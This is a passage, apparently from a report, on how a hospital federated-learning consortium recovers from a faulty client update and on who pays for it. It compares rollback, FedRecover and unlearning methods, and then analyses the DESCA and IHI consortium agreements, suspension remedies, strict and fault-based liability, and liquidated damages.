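3. The faulty hospital corrects its data. If it can't, the coordinator excludes it.
4. The hospitals train again from the saved model.
5. They test the new model on fresh cases as if it were a first release, and also on the X-rays that the old one missed.

If the software upgrade took effect in round 40 of 120, the coordinator can restore the model from round 39, and the hospitals repeat 81 rounds. Cao, Jia and colleagues (2022) warn in *FedRecover* that a server often does not know when an attack began, so no saved model is certain to be clean. The hospital's software log may show when an accidental fault began, but after an intrusion it is safer to retrain from scratch.

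In *Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025), the server automatically discards a training round if the clients' average loss is more than a set multiple of the previous round's. If that multiple is 1.1, a slow fault could raise the loss by 10% per round and more than double it in ten rounds without triggering the rule.

Excluding the hospital from future rounds does not repair the model. *FedTrident* (2026) explains that each global model shapes the next round of local training, so old updates still affect the model. Its remedy is to subtract the client's average past contribution. In the faulty round, subtracting −0.8 from 0.1 gives 0.9, close to the honest average of 1.0, but this does not undo the faulty update's effect on the other hospitals' training in later rounds.

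### Full retraining or a shortcut

FedRecover retrains from the beginning without the bad clients but estimates most of the remaining clients' updates. The estimate for a client is

old update + H × (new model − old model),

where H describes how the client's updates change with the model. If a hospital sent 1.0 when the parameter was 0, and its updates fall by 0.5 for each unit that the parameter rises, the estimate at 0.4 is 0.8. The clients calculate real updates in the first 20 rounds, every tenth round after that, the last five rounds, and whenever an estimate is suspiciously large.

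In a 2,000-round test with 100 clients, 40 of them malicious, FedRecover saved the clients 88% of their work and matched the error rate of full retraining. With the same settings and no suspicious estimates, a run of 101 rounds, the shortest in Malkani's hospital experiments, would save 68%, because it would need real updates in 32 rounds. FedRecover's mathematical guarantee assumes a bowl-shaped error function, which neural networks do not have.

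Other methods, known as federated unlearning, try to remove a client's influence from a trained model. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) propose one called FAUN in *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery*. FAUN averages each malicious client's last ten updates and uses a small clean dataset to find a nearby, more harmful direction. It subtracts the result from the model for ten rounds, then continues training with the good clients. They compared FAUN with other methods on handwritten digits, using 20 clients, six of them malicious. Before repair, an attack on overall accuracy had reduced it to 70.4%, and in a separate test a backdoor worked on 99.8% of images marked with its trigger.

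| Method | Accuracy after sabotage and repair | Backdoor success after repair | Time, sabotage / backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | 97.8% | 0.3% | 406 / 406 s |
| FedRecover | 92.7% | 0.5% | 790 / 744 s |
| FedEraser | 95.3% | 1.1% | 490 / 490 s |
| Crab | 93.6% | 0.8% | 376 / 338 s |
| FAUN | 96.3% | 0.5% | 124 / 124 s |

FedRecover took longer than full retraining here. Its 88% saving counted only the clients' work, but the server also takes time to compute its estimates. FAUN was faster only because it ran 50 rounds instead of 200. It needed 2.5 seconds per round, compared with 2.0 for full retraining, so 50 rounds of retraining would have taken about 102 seconds. The comparison therefore depends on how good a retrained model is after 50 rounds.

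It is hard to prove that unlearning worked. *Towards Verifiable Federated Unlearning* (2025) describes a gap between removing a client's influence and proving to others that it is gone. *Asynchronous Federated Unlearning with Invariance Calibration for Medical Imaging* (2026) uses a backdoor in the target client's data to trace that client's influence. After unlearning, the model responded to the backdoor almost as rarely as a retrained model did. The study also compared the two models' parameters, which is sensible because the backdoor can disappear while other effects of the client's data remain.

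Tests designed for privacy can also give a good score to a bad result. *Not All Retained Clients Are Equal* (2026), which simulates one client with flipped labels, treats low accuracy on the removed client's data as a sign of success. That makes sense if accuracy is measured against the flipped labels, because a model that matches them is wrong. If it is measured against the correct labels, low accuracy would mean that the model performs poorly on that hospital's patients. *f-FUM* (2026) tests against both the correct and the swapped labels. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Federated Unlearning via the Lens of Memorization*, argue that unlearning should preserve what the remaining clients' data also support, as retraining does.

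A network of ten hospitals should normally retrain. FedRecover was designed for phones and small sensors, whereas a hospital network may need only hours or days to repeat a run. Retraining also leaves the partners less to dispute afterwards, although it does not remove the influence of a second faulty hospital that nobody has noticed.

### Records from the first round

Partners can't reconstruct these records later, so they should keep them from the start:

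- each round's global model, combining rule, client weights, code version and random seeds
- each hospital's signed update, arrival time and reported number of cases
- anomaly scores, gate results, and the reasons for each decision to accept or exclude an update
- each hospital's label counts, dataset fingerprints and software changes
- each released version, where clinics used it, and which version read which X-ray

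Saving the updates from every round takes little space at this scale. A model with 1.3 million parameters takes up about 5 MB, so ten updates and a global model for each of 243 rounds come to about 14 GB. In a test of 1,500 rounds, FLForensics classified 97% of clients correctly from only ten saved rounds, but a brief fault could easily fall between saved rounds. FedTrident saves space by storing only a running total for each client, which would hide a short fault. For example, a hospital that sent 1.0 in 39 rounds and −8 in one would have a total of 31, not far from the normal 40.

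Abtahi and colleagues estimate that an attack through one institution could go unnoticed for more than a year, so deleting updates when training ends would be too early. A reasonable rule is to keep the records while clinics use the model or any successor built on it, and then until the time limit for legal claims, which varies by country, has passed.

Storing individual updates conflicts with privacy because the updates can reveal patients' X-rays. Jia and colleagues and FedRecover both acknowledge that stored updates create an extra risk if someone breaks into the server after training. With secure aggregation, the coordinator never has individual updates.

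One compromise is for each hospital to store its own updates while the coordinator keeps only their signed fingerprints. A hospital could not alter an old update unnoticed, but it could delete one, so the contract should specify the consequences of a missing record. Alternatively, the coordinator can encrypt the stored updates and divide the key so that several partners must agree to open them. *PDLRecover* (2025) splits the stored history into secret shares and can still use it to rebuild the model.

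### Use in a dispute

Technical evidence can establish quite firmly that a hospital sent a particular update and that the update changed the model. Whether sending it was a breach depends on what the hospital had promised. The best evidence of a breach will usually be inside the hospital, where an auditor can compare the exported labels with the clinical record. An anomaly score of 61 is a good reason to order such an audit, but it isn't proof of a breach, since the children's hospital scored 13.5 without doing anything wrong.

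Harm to the model is easier to trace to faulty labels than harm to a patient. Repeated training runs with the faulty and corrected labels can show that the fault lowered sensitivity by about 8 points, which may be enough to support a claim for the cost of retraining. A patient's claim also depends on whether the doctor relied on the model and whether earlier treatment would have helped, which training runs cannot show.

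An influence score or Shapley value alone should not decide a claim. Neither the contribution scores nor FLForensics has a known error rate for a network of ten real hospitals. The partners could estimate the error rate by swapping labels at a randomly chosen hospital in a test run and checking whether the method identifies that hospital. Someone other than the coordinator should do the analysis, because a mistake by the coordinator may have caused the harm.

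## What do existing consortium agreements provide?

If the other nine hospitals can prove that the tenth hospital's swapped labels lowered the model's sensitivity, the agreement all ten signed before training began will mostly determine whether they can make it pay or leave the consortium.

Contracts seem to be standard in networks of organisations. *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice* (Kuo, Yadav and Smith, 2025) reports interviews with 21 people from software platforms, research groups and organisations that hold data, mainly in healthcare and finance. All 21 reported that legal contracts governed their projects. The contracts covered the training protocol, the data expected from each partner, access to the model and its use, and penalties for violations. Ten interviewees were still working on proofs of concept, so contracts are also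 used before a system is finished.

Kuo and colleagues conclude that contracts add no defence against attacks but give partners a legal means of retaliation and enough trust to go ahead with the collaboration. In the ten-hospital example, a contract would not have stopped the −8 from reaching the coordinator, and the partners could retaliate only if they could show who sent it. It is not clear from the interviews how large the penalties are or whether anyone has ever enforced one.

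In all the deployments, a single trusted party coordinated the training and handled both contracting and aggregation. One interviewee in finance said that outside partners wanted to talk only to the coordinator. If each partner also contracts only with the coordinator, the nine other hospitals have no contract with the tenth and may have to claim through the coordinator. A single agreement among all partners avoids this problem, but every partner's legal team has to approve it. The interviewees also described a lack of common standards, which forces each new network to negotiate from scratch. A template saves some of that work.

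### Basic contract terms

Whether a hospital has breached the contract depends on the kind of promise it made. A warranty is a promise that something is true, so a hospital that warrants that its labels are correct is usually in breach if they are wrong, however careful it was. A duty to take reasonable measures is weaker, because the hospital breaches it only by being careless, for example by installing a software upgrade and never checking the next export.

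Contracts usually limit what a party in breach must pay. Direct loss, such as the cost of retraining the model, follows naturally from the breach. Indirect loss is a more remote consequence, such as the income hospitals lose while the detector is out of use. Legal systems distinguish between the two differently, so many contracts list examples. A liability cap limits the total a party must pay. An indemnity adds to what a party must pay by committing that party to cover another's specified losses, often those from claims by outsiders such as patients.

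Many of these limits do not apply to wilful misconduct or gross negligence. Wilful misconduct is deliberate wrongdoing, such as swapping labels to corrupt the model. Gross negligence is a serious lack of care without intent. Overlooking one faulty export is probably ordinary negligence. Sending the same faulty updates for weeks after the coordinator has reported an anomaly score of 61 might be gross negligence, although courts would differ.

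Termination for default means ending a partner's participation because of a serious breach.

### The DESCA template

DESCA's *Model Consortium Agreement for Horizon Europe* (2024) is a free template for projects with EU research funding. BayFOR's *Expert Knowledge* (2025), an article by a Bavarian research-funding agency, calls it the de facto standard for European research projects. Five of its clauses matter most for a harmful update:

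- Clause 4.1 requires each partner to take reasonable care that whatever information or materials it gives the others are accurate. Partners must also promptly report any problem likely to affect the project.
- Clause 4.3 makes a partner responsible for its subcontractors.
- Clause 5.1 rules out any warranty that information or materials are sufficient or fit for purpose, and makes the recipient solely liable for how it uses them.
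- Clause 5.2 excludes indirect loss, such as lost profit, revenue or contracts, unless the breach concerns confidentiality. It caps a partner's total liability to all the others together at once or twice its share of the project's costs. Neither limit applies to wilful acts or gross negligence.
- Clause 5.3 makes each partner solely liable for harm to outsiders that results from its own work or from its own use of the results.

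Clauses 4.1 and 5.1 are more consistent than they first appear. The tenth hospital promises to take reasonable care that its updates are accurate, but not that they will be useful. If it tested the upgrade properly and still missed the fault, it has probably not breached clause 4.1.

These clauses come from version 2.0, which version 2.1 replaced in March 2026. BayFOR's *DESCA 2.1 released* (2026) lists the main changes, including a new subsection on claims against auxiliary persons (people who carry out a partner's work) and updates for changes in Belgian law. It lists no change to the cap or the excluded losses.

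### The IHI template

The Innovative Health Initiative (IHI) is a partnership between the EU and associations of drug, device and health-technology companies. Its template consortium agreement, IHI (2025), covers losses among the partners in clause 12.1 and claims by outsiders in clause 12.2.

Clause 12.1 protects the recipient of a bad update less than DESCA does. It excludes any warranty of accuracy, as well as of sufficiency and fitness for purpose. The supplier has only the obligations the agreement expressly states, and the recipient is entirely responsible for any loss or injury that results from its own use. The clause excludes liability for indirect loss except after wilful misconduct. Exceptions for gross negligence and breach of confidentiality apply only if the partners include them when they draft the agreement.

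The cap in clause 12.1 is optional too, and without it the template sets no maximum. The cap limits what one partner owes another for one claim, or a series of connected claims, to 1 million euros or twice the value of the liable partner's contribution, whichever is higher. The partners can change the 1 million euro figure, which is in square brackets. Because the cap applies to each claimant separately, nine hospitals could in theory recover up to 9 million euros from the tenth with a 1 million euro cap.

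Clause 12.2 contains an indemnity. A partner must cover the others' losses from outsiders' claims if those claims arise from any of the following:

- its material breach of a representation, warranty or covenant (a promise to do something)
- its gross negligence or wilful misconduct
- its infringement of an outsider's intellectual property

The indemnity has the same exclusion of indirect loss and the same optional cap as clause 12.1. It is also reduced to the extent that the claiming partner's own material breach or gross negligence caused the loss. A hospital that put the detector into clinical use without the agreed tests might therefore recover less.

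The partner that pays also controls the case. In an earlier version, IHI (2022), the paying partner chooses the lawyers and directs the defence or settlement, and the partner facing the claim may not admit liability or try to settle without the paying partner's consent. If a patient sued the hospital that missed the pneumonia, the tenth hospital would run the defence.

The 2025 version added a waiver of non-contractual claims against the other partners and the people who do their work. To the extent the law allows, this would prevent the nine hospitals from suing the technician who installed the upgrade. The partners can choose whether to extend this protection to subcontractors, but the tenth hospital remains liable for its subcontractors either way. BayFOR describes a similar rule in DESCA's 2025 template for associated partners, which join a project without EU funding. Under that rule,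 representatives, employees and auxiliary persons owe compensation only for intent or gross negligence.

### Do these texts cover updates?

Neither template defines a model update, so the partners would have to fit it into a broader category.

Clause 4.1 of DESCA covers client updates fairly easily, because it applies to "any information or materials" and an update is information. But the partner has to supply the update to "the other Parties". A university that coordinates the training is a party if it has signed the agreement. A software company that runs the server under a separate contract is not a party, so a hospital that sent it a harmful update could argue that the update went to an outsider, even though the merged model still carried the effect to the hospital's partners.

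Under the IHI template, an update probably counts as a result of the project. The definition of "Results" includes data, software, know-how and information "whatever its form or nature", and the definition of know-how mentions models. According to a drafting note, partners may also want a separate category for predictive models and algorithms. These provisions were evidently written for finished models, not for the thousand or more updates that ten hospitals exchange over a hundred rounds.

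Even if the update counts as a result, the other partners still have to show that the tenth hospital breached a duty. The most useful duty is scientific data integrity, which requires partners to ensure that scientific data are accurate, complete, consistent and attributable. This is stricter than DESCA's requirement to take reasonable measures. However, IHI defines scientific data as research data that are project results and not personal data. The tenth hospital's X-rays and labels concern identifiable patients, so the duty does not cover them, even if the hospital has replaced names with codes.

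The update may fall within the duty, unless it reveals so much about patients that it also counts as personal data. The hospital's strictest duty may therefore depend on how easily someone could reconstruct an X-ray from its update. The tenth hospital would also cite clause 12.1, which rules out any warranty of accuracy. Its partners could reply that the same clause preserves the agreement's express obligations, including the integrity duty. Their argument seems stronger, but it relies on an integrity clause designed for research records.

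### A hypothetical loss of one million euros

In this invented case, the tenth hospital's swapped labels cost the other nine 120,000 euros for retraining, 80,000 for testing the new model and 300,000 in lost income. A patient whose pneumonia the detector missed also wins 500,000 euros from one of the nine, bringing the total to 1 million. The ten hospitals split the project's cost of 1.5 million euros equally, so the tenth hospital's share is 150,000. Under DESCA, its liability cap is therefore 150,000 or 300,000 euros, depending on whether the partners chose once or twice the share.

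The table assumes that the partners can prove causation and a material breach. The breach would be a lack of reasonable care under DESCA and a violation of the integrity duty under IHI. Amounts are in thousands of euros.

| Loss | Amount | DESCA, ordinary negligence | DESCA, gross negligence | IHI, ordinary negligence | IHI, gross negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
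| Revalidation | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Lost income | 300 | 0 | 300 | 0 | 0, or 300 with the optional exception |
| Patient's claim | 500 | 0 to 500 | 0 to 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Total after any cap | 1,000 | 150 (cap of one share) or 200 to 300 (two shares) | 500 to 1,000 | 700 | 700 or 1,000 |

Under DESCA, if the negligence is ordinary and liability is capped at one share, the nine hospitals would bear 850,000 euros of the 1 million euro loss. They would not recover the full cost of retraining and revalidation. A cap of two shares would cover those costs and leave 100,000 euros for the patient's claim, if the hospital that paid the patient can recover any of that payment.

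That is uncertain because clause 5.3 points to two hospitals. The tenth hospital harmed the patient through its work on the project, and the treating hospital did so through its use of the results. Under the drafters' notes, the final cost falls on the partner whose work or use of the results caused the damage, but the notes do not explain how to divide the cost if both hospitals caused it. Clause 5.1 favours the tenth hospital because it makes the recipient liable for its own use. According to the notes, the limits in clause 5.2 cover only contractual liability, so a claim on another legal basis might avoid the cap.

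IHI is clearer on the patient's claim because clause 12.2 is an express indemnity. The tenth hospital might object that clause 12.1 makes recipients responsible for injuries from their own use. But only the intellectual property part of clause 12.2 is subject to clause 12.1, which suggests that the indemnity for material breach and gross negligence applies regardless. The optional cap makes no difference here. Twice the hospital's share is only 300,000 euros, so the limit is 1 million euros per partner, and none of the nine has lost more than that.

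The result under IHI depends heavily on whether the integrity duty covers updates. If neither that duty nor any other express duty covers them, the tenth hospital owes nothing for ordinary negligence. If it was grossly negligent, it would owe the 500,000 euros for the patient's claim, but probably nothing for the partners' own losses. Under DESCA, a hospital that had taken reasonable care would owe nothing for retraining, revalidation or lost income.

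The tenth hospital could also dispute the 80,000 euros for revalidation. It could argue that testing a model for clinical use is part of the other hospitals' use of the results, which is at their own risk. If that argument succeeded, the direct loss would be only the 120,000 euros for retraining.

Another weakness of the DESCA cap for federated learning is that it depends on a partner's budget, not on its influence over the model. If the centre that dominates the skin-lesion dataset had only a tenth of the project's budget, its cap would be as low as in this example. The drafters' notes advise checking the figure for partners without EU funding, whose share may be very small, and adapting the limit case by case.

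Neither set of limits binds the patient, who has signed nothing.

### Removing the partner

DESCA sets out a procedure for dealing with a partner in breach. The general assembly, in which the partners make their decisions, identifies the breach, and the coordinator gives formal notice. If the coordinator is in breach, the assembly appoints another partner to give notice. The partner in breach then has 30 days to remedy it. If the breach is substantial and the partner does not or cannot remedy it in that time, the assembly may declare a default and end the partner's participation.

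This pace suits late reports better than faulty updates. A five-hour run like NVIDIA's benchmark could finish more than a hundred times in 30 days. The procedure does not address whether the coordinator may hold back the hospital's updates in the meantime. A hospital that repairs its export within the 30 days may avoid a default, although the damage to the model remains. The hospital's partners could still claim the cost of that damage.

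Removing a partner takes more agreement under IHI's 2022 text. All the other partners must vote for exclusion and agree on who will take over the work before asking the funding body to end that partner's participation. In a consortium of ten, one ally of the tenth hospital could block the request. The funding body can also remove a partner itself for breaching the grant agreement. IHI's 2025 version requires a partner in breach to pay the reasonable extra costs of having others take over its tasks when it leaves. This payment might cover labelling replacement X-rays at another hospital, but it would not restore the variety of patients the model has lost.

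### What clinical networks have published

Some health-data networks have published their agreements or templates, but these were not necessarily written for model updates. The Swiss Personalized Health Network's *Legal Agreement Templates*, refined over eight years of multi-institution projects, govern the sharing of sensitive health data between institutions. They cover data use, ownership, publications, intellectual property and liability. A federated network also needs rules on data. Malpetti and colleagues note that each organisation remains legally responsible for the data it controls, while those who process data on its behalf take on duties by contract. But rules on data access do not determine who pays when a hospital's update damages the model.

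DARWIN EU's *Framework Agreement* comes closer to federated work, because the network's data partners run analyses on their own data. The European Medicines Agency uses the network to obtain studies based on health records. The agreement's definitions refer to study protocols, statistical analysis plans and reports, and people who only run an algorithm or a query do not count as investigators. These terms suit a study with a beginning and an end better than a model that changes in every training round.

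The US National Cancer Institute (NCI) has announced consortium documents that it has not yet published. According to NCI's *Federated Learning*, the institute and the participating centres have been working on a member agreement and a transactional agreement, which will set out the consortium's rules and procedures. They are also drafting bylaws that will describe the committees and how they operate. The names suggest that the member agreement will cover joining the network and the transactional agreement will cover individual projects, but NCI's description does not specify what each will cover or include any terms on liability.

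The institute is also preparing to train models while this legal work continues. In 2025, it tested connections with three cancer centres, in Hawaii, Florida and North Carolina. In 2026, it is funding four centres to combine small adapters for MedGemma, a medical language model, to match patients with clinical trials. It is also developing model cards, which are standard descriptions of a model's purpose, data requirements, privacy measures and performance. A model card could help partners show what a model was supposed to do, but it does not give them a right to compensation.

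The institute wants the network to eventually support itself from the value of its work. Lost income would then be a substantial part of any loss, and both European templates exclude liability for it in cases of ordinary negligence.

STRONG-AYA, a European consortium for teenagers and young adults with cancer, has described its agreements in more detail. It links data from the Netherlands, France, Italy, Poland and the UK. *A Blueprint for National and International Healthcare Data Ecosystems* (Stark, Lindner and colleagues, 2026) lists consortium agreements, data access framework agreements, data protection impact assessments and agreements with the company that hosts the infrastructure. The legal structure follows open examples from Medical Data Works, a Dutch company. As of November 2026, the consortium promises to release redacted versions of its own documents once they are final.

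The hosting agreement may be as important as the one among the hospitals. An independent contractor runs STRONG-AYA's infrastructure for a fee and has no rights to the data or the intellectual property. If the central computer combined correct results wrongly, no hospital would be at fault, and compensation would depend largely on the contractor's agreement. Stark and colleagues also describe safeguards against bad code. Code must be open source and pass independent validation and a malware check before any hospital runs it. These checks would not catch a hospital that runs the approved code on mislabelled records.

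## Which contractual remedies fit a harmful update?

The consortium templates contain no specific rules for model updates, so partners have to add their own. A fair starting point is to make each party responsible for what it controls. Only the tenth hospital could check its data export after the software upgrade, and only the coordinator could test the update of −8 before averaging it with the others. The terms proposed below apply that principle, and several borrow from two US agreements for exchanging patient records, whose members also depend on one another's data.

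### Duties for each side

Contracts between hospitals and AI vendors offer a partial template. The law firm Morgan Lewis recommends allocating liability by cause, and its list of causes includes poor data from the hospital and faulty mapping of health-record fields. Swapped labels are a mapping fault, so this approach carries over well. In a sample clause from ArentFox Schiff's *AI Service Agreements in Health Care*, the vendor warrants that the model's outputs will meet agreed accuracy standards. Promises like this about the finished product don't carry over well, because a hospital can't sensibly guarantee the accuracy of a model that nine others also train.

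A consortium could instead require each hospital to:

- compare label counts with the previous export, and ten random images with the clinical record, whenever its data or software changes
- protect its training machine and signing key to an agreed standard
- tell the coordinator before it changes software, scanners or coding practice that could affect the training data
- stop sending updates as soon as it suspects a fault, and report the fault within 24 hours

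eHealth Exchange's *Restatement II of the DURSA* (2019), the contract among members of a US network for exchanging patient records, gives members five business days to report a harmful security event, or 24 hours if it is likely to affect a federal agency. Training can move much faster than that. NVIDIA's 100-round benchmark took about three minutes per round, so a hospital that kept sending updates for 24 hours could spoil 480 rounds. Stopping at once therefore matters more than the deadline for the report.

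Under the same contract, members promise that what they send accurately represents the data in their systems, but they accept no liability for its clinical accuracy. If that rule applied to training labels, the tenth hospital would be in breach because its export misstates correct clinical records, while a hospital that accurately exported a doctor's wrong diagnosis would not. The promise is a warranty, so a member can breach it without being at fault. Partners who want liability to depend on fault should instead require only reasonable steps to keep the export consistent with the record.

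The coordinator should run every agreed test, combine the updates by the agreed rule, tell a hospital promptly when its update fails, and keep the records needed to trace a fault. It should also restore an earlier model when necessary, because nobody else can easily do so. Duan, Li and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Open Federated Learning Platforms* that only the server has the full training history.

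Coordinators can also cheat or skip steps. *AuditFL* (2026), a design for networks that anyone can join, accounts for the possibility that a coordinator leaves out updates or uses a weak scoring rule. It makes the coordinator's actions in each round public so that others can replay them. In a hospital network, the coordinator could simply send every partner a signed record of the tests it ran. If the coordinator could not later produce the record of a test, the partners would be entitled to treat that test as skipped.

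### Remedies from mild to severe

Weak evidence is enough for a step that imposes little burden and is easy to reverse, but burdensome or permanent steps need stronger evidence and a better chance to object. The table lists proposed terms based on this principle. "Expert" means an independent expert whom the partners choose in advance.

| Remedy | Trigger | Proof needed | Time limit | Right to contest |
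|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold an update | high anomaly score or failed test | the score or test result | two working days, then a retest or an end to the hold | retest on new cases |
| Require correction | failed retest, or the hospital's own report | the test results or the report | correction plan within three working days | objection to the expert |
| Suspend from training | likely serious harm, or no correction plan | preliminary investigation | reasons within 12 hours, decision within five working days of the reply | reply within three working days, then the expert |
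| Restore an earlier model | faulty update in the current or released model | saved updates and models | at once, with a review within five working days | expert review while the older model stays in use |
| Recover repair costs | retraining or retesting after a fault | the costs and their link to the update, plus a breach if one partner is to pay everything | claim within six months of the repair | expert decision on the amount and any breach |
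| Claim damages or an indemnity | loss from a breach | breach, causation and amount | notice within 30 days of learning of the loss | expert opinion, then court |
| Withdraw model rights | repeated serious breach, or refusal to pay | proven breach | 30 days' notice and a safe transition for patients | expert decision before the withdrawal |
| Expel | serious breach without repair, or deliberate harm | proven breach | 30 days to repair, or 60 if work is under way | appeal to the expert while the suspension continues |

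The suspension terms closely follow eHealth Exchange's. Its coordinating committee may suspend a member after a preliminary investigation if there is a substantial likelihood of an immediate threat or irreparable harm. The committee must give reasons within 12 hours, the member should answer within three business days, and the committee reviews any correction plan within five. This process is much faster than DESCA's 30-day procedure.

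The grounds for suspension need to include bad data. Under ONC's *Common Agreement 2.1* (2024), the contract for the US national health-record exchange, one network may stop exchanging records with another over reasonable concerns about privacy, security, accuracy or quality. It must then start the dispute process within 30 days. The corresponding rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, *QHIN suspensions* (2024), lists only privacy and security. A federated consortium should copy the longer list, because a mislabelled export threatens accuracy without exposing any patient's data.

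A suspension should also be no wider than necessary. A Microsoft template for shared databases limits suspension to what the event requires and provides for prompt restoration. In federated learning, a hospital with a broken export should therefore stop sending updates but can usually keep using the model. The two rights are easy to separate. *Admission Mechanisms for Scalable Federated Health Data Collaboration* (Fenoglio, Nieroda and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a third simulated hospital could send updates but could not use the resulting model, which is the reverse of what a suspended hospital needs. The system also signed a record of every decision to allow or deny a request, which would help a hospital contest a decision.

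The same experiment suggests how much expelling a partner could weaken the model. When the third hospital contributed, the share of cancer-related tissue images that the model recognised rose from 50.2% to 67.4%. The researchers themselves divided the images among the hospitals, so a real partner's contribution may matter less. Still, partners who expel a hospital with rare cases will probably make their next model worse.

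Unlike the other severe steps, restoring an earlier model protects patients without blaming anyone, so the coordinator should be able to do it before the partners have settled who was at fault. But *Federated learning, ethics, and the double black box problem in medical AI* warns that withdrawing a model from every site could disrupt care, so each hospital needs a plan for working with the older version or without any model.

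### What an anomaly score can justify

An anomaly score can justify a hold even if most flagged updates are harmless. At FedMAST's error rates, with one bad update in 100, the coordinator would hold about 16 good updates for every bad one. Holding them is worthwhile if including a bad update does more than 16 times as much damage as leaving out a good one, which is plausible when retraining costs 120,000 euros. But a hold without a time limit would amount to excluding the children's hospital.

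A one-in-17 chance is far too low to prove a breach, and under a fault-based agreement even proof that the update did harm would not be enough.

Some technical designs also avoid severe consequences after a single warning. *VeilFL* (2026) lets clients take part anonymously and checks the size of their updates. It uses two stages of accountability because revealing a client's identity after one oversized update may be too harsh if the cause was an accident. In *Trustless Federated Learning at Edge-Scale* (2025), participants lose 10% to 30% of a deposit, but only for provable faults such as an invalid cryptographic proof. Contributions that differ widely from the average only reduce a multiplier on the client's reward by 0.1. Even so, a children's hospital with a multiplier of 1.0 could fall to the minimum of 0.8 in two rounds.

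Automatic reputation scores can also penalize the wrong clients. *Fast, Private, and Protected* lowers the reputation of every client that took part in a bad round. Honest clients regain their reputation in later rounds that don't include the attacker. If ten hospitals all took part in every round, their scores would fall together and would not show which hospital sent the harmful update.

### Who should pay for a fault?

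Under fault-based liability, the tenth hospital pays for the harm its update caused only if it breached a duty. Under strict liability, it pays even if it was careful. Under no-fault sharing, the partners split the repair costs regardless of who caused them.

These rules give hospitals different reasons to be careful. Suppose a label check costs a hospital 5,000 euros and prevents an expected 20,000 euros in repair costs. Under strict liability, the check saves the hospital the full 20,000, so it is worth buying. If ten hospitals share repair costs equally, it saves the hospital only 2,000, so the hospital may not bother. Under fault-based liability, the hospital has good reason to run the check if the agreement or a court would require it. Strict liability therefore encourages precautions that the partners did not think to write down.

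Strict liability also makes compensation easier, because the partners do not need evidence from inside the tenth hospital that it was careless. *Acting with AI* (2026), a study of liability for AI agents, accepts that pure strict liability compensates victims better when evidence of how the harm arose is unavailable. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) mentions lower litigation costs as another advantage. It also observes that US product liability has drifted back towards negligence for design and warning defects, so courts have found it hard to abandon fault. Even under strict liability, the partners would still have to prove which hospital's update caused the harm.

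The main objection to strict liability is that it gives hospitals a reason to hide errors. Suppose a hospital discovers its own error and would owe 700,000 euros if it reported the error. If it stays silent, it owes that amount only if someone else finds out, so silence is cheaper on average unless discovery is certain. If prompt reporting reduced the bill to 20,000 euros, silence would be cheaper on average only if the chance of discovery were below about 3%. Fault-based liability has the same problem when the hospital has been careless.

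Research on hospital staff suggests that this risk is real. *Experiences and Perceptions of Registered Nurses Who Work in Acute Care*, a research review, found that nurses overwhelmingly said they feared reporting incidents. *Adverse event reporting and patient safety* describes how punishment and concern about litigation discourage openness. These findings concern individual staff and their employers, not contracts between hospitals, but the person who notices swapped labels will usually be a technician or a radiologist, who may be even less willing to speak up if the hospital could lose 700,000 euros.

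Strict liability could also drive away small hospitals. If each hospital has a 2% chance per year of causing a loss of 700,000 euros, its expected cost is 14,000 euros a year. A large hospital that gains 100,000 euros a year from the model would stay, while a small one that gains 10,000 would leave. Insurance can spread the risk but does not remove the average cost. If small hospitals leave, the network could lose data on patients whom no other hospital treats.

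For most hospital consortia, fault-based liability with no-fault sharing of repair costs seems the best compromise. A hospital that breaks a duty would pay for the repair. But the hospitals would share the cost equally if nobody broke a duty, or if the hospital at fault reported the problem within 24 hours of learning of it. This protection for prompt reporting should not cover gross negligence or deliberate harm. Because it weakens the incentive to prevent faults, the partners should audit the required checks occasionally, even when nothing has gone wrong.

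The amount at stake also depends on the model's design. *Fed-FBD* (2026) proposes dividing the model into blocks, each with a small, known set of contributors. A fault would then affect fewer blocks, and the partners might not have to retrain the whole model.

### Sums fixed in advance

Partners can avoid arguing about the size of a loss by agreeing on the amount beforehand. Suppose the 120,000 euros for retraining pays for the 81 rounds that follow the software upgrade. That is about 1,480 euros per round, so the agreement could charge a partner in breach 1,500 euros for each round the others must repeat. The partner would owe 3,000 euros for two repeated rounds and 121,500 euros for all 81. The party claiming the money would still have to prove the breach.

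Under English law, a fixed sum payable on breach is an unenforceable penalty if it is "out of all proportion" to the other party's legitimate interest in performance. The UK Supreme Court set out this test in *Cavendish Square Holding BV v Talal El Makdessi* (2015). That interest can go beyond compensation. In an appeal decided alongside that case, the court upheld an £85 charge on a driver who overstayed a two-hour parking limit, because the charge helped keep spaces available and paid for running the scheme.

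The US test is closer to compensation for loss. *Liquidated Damages Provisions* (Ferak and Mair, 2017) quotes the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of US contract law, which allows a fixed amount that is reasonable in light of the anticipated or actual loss and the difficulty of proving it. Courts generally also look for an intention to fix damages in advance. Under the federal case law in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Liquidated Damages Provisions*, the party challenging the clause has the burden of proof, and the other side need not prove its actual loss.

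A charge per repeated round would probably satisfy the English test because it rises with the harm. A flat charge of 120,000 euros for any failed update would be open to challenge in both countries, since an update that the coordinator held may have cost almost nothing. Under US law, even the charge per round could be unenforceable if the partners can easily prove their computing bills. Fixed sums suit losses that are hard to measure better, such as staff time at ten hospitals.

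The two tests could treat a charge for late reporting differently. An English court might enforce a charge of 2,000 euros per day even if the delay did no harm, because the partners have a legitimate interest in early warnings. In the US, the partners would be safer if they recorded how they had estimated the loss from a day's delay. Ferak and Mair, who write about franchises, also advise specifying the type of breach and stating that the payment is compensation. Partners using another country's law would need to check its rule.

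The English rule can also apply to a loss of model rights, because it covers forfeited deposits and transfers of assets as well as payments. A clause that took away the model after one late report might therefore fail. In *Cavendish*, a seller who competed with the business he had sold lost the last two instalments of the price. The court upheld this because he earned the price partly by not competing. A consortium's clause might similarly be safer if hospitals earned access to each new model by sending tested updates.

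### Caps, insurance and an independent expert

Repair costs and patient claims need different caps because repair costs are predictable, while a patient's claim can be much larger. ArentFox Schiff reports that parties to health-AI contracts negotiate higher limits, known as supercaps, for patient harm and other high-risk claims. This practice also suits consortia, since patients can suffer the same injuries whoever supplied the faulty part. However, a hospital that contributes updates usually can't build the extra risk into a price, as a vendor can.

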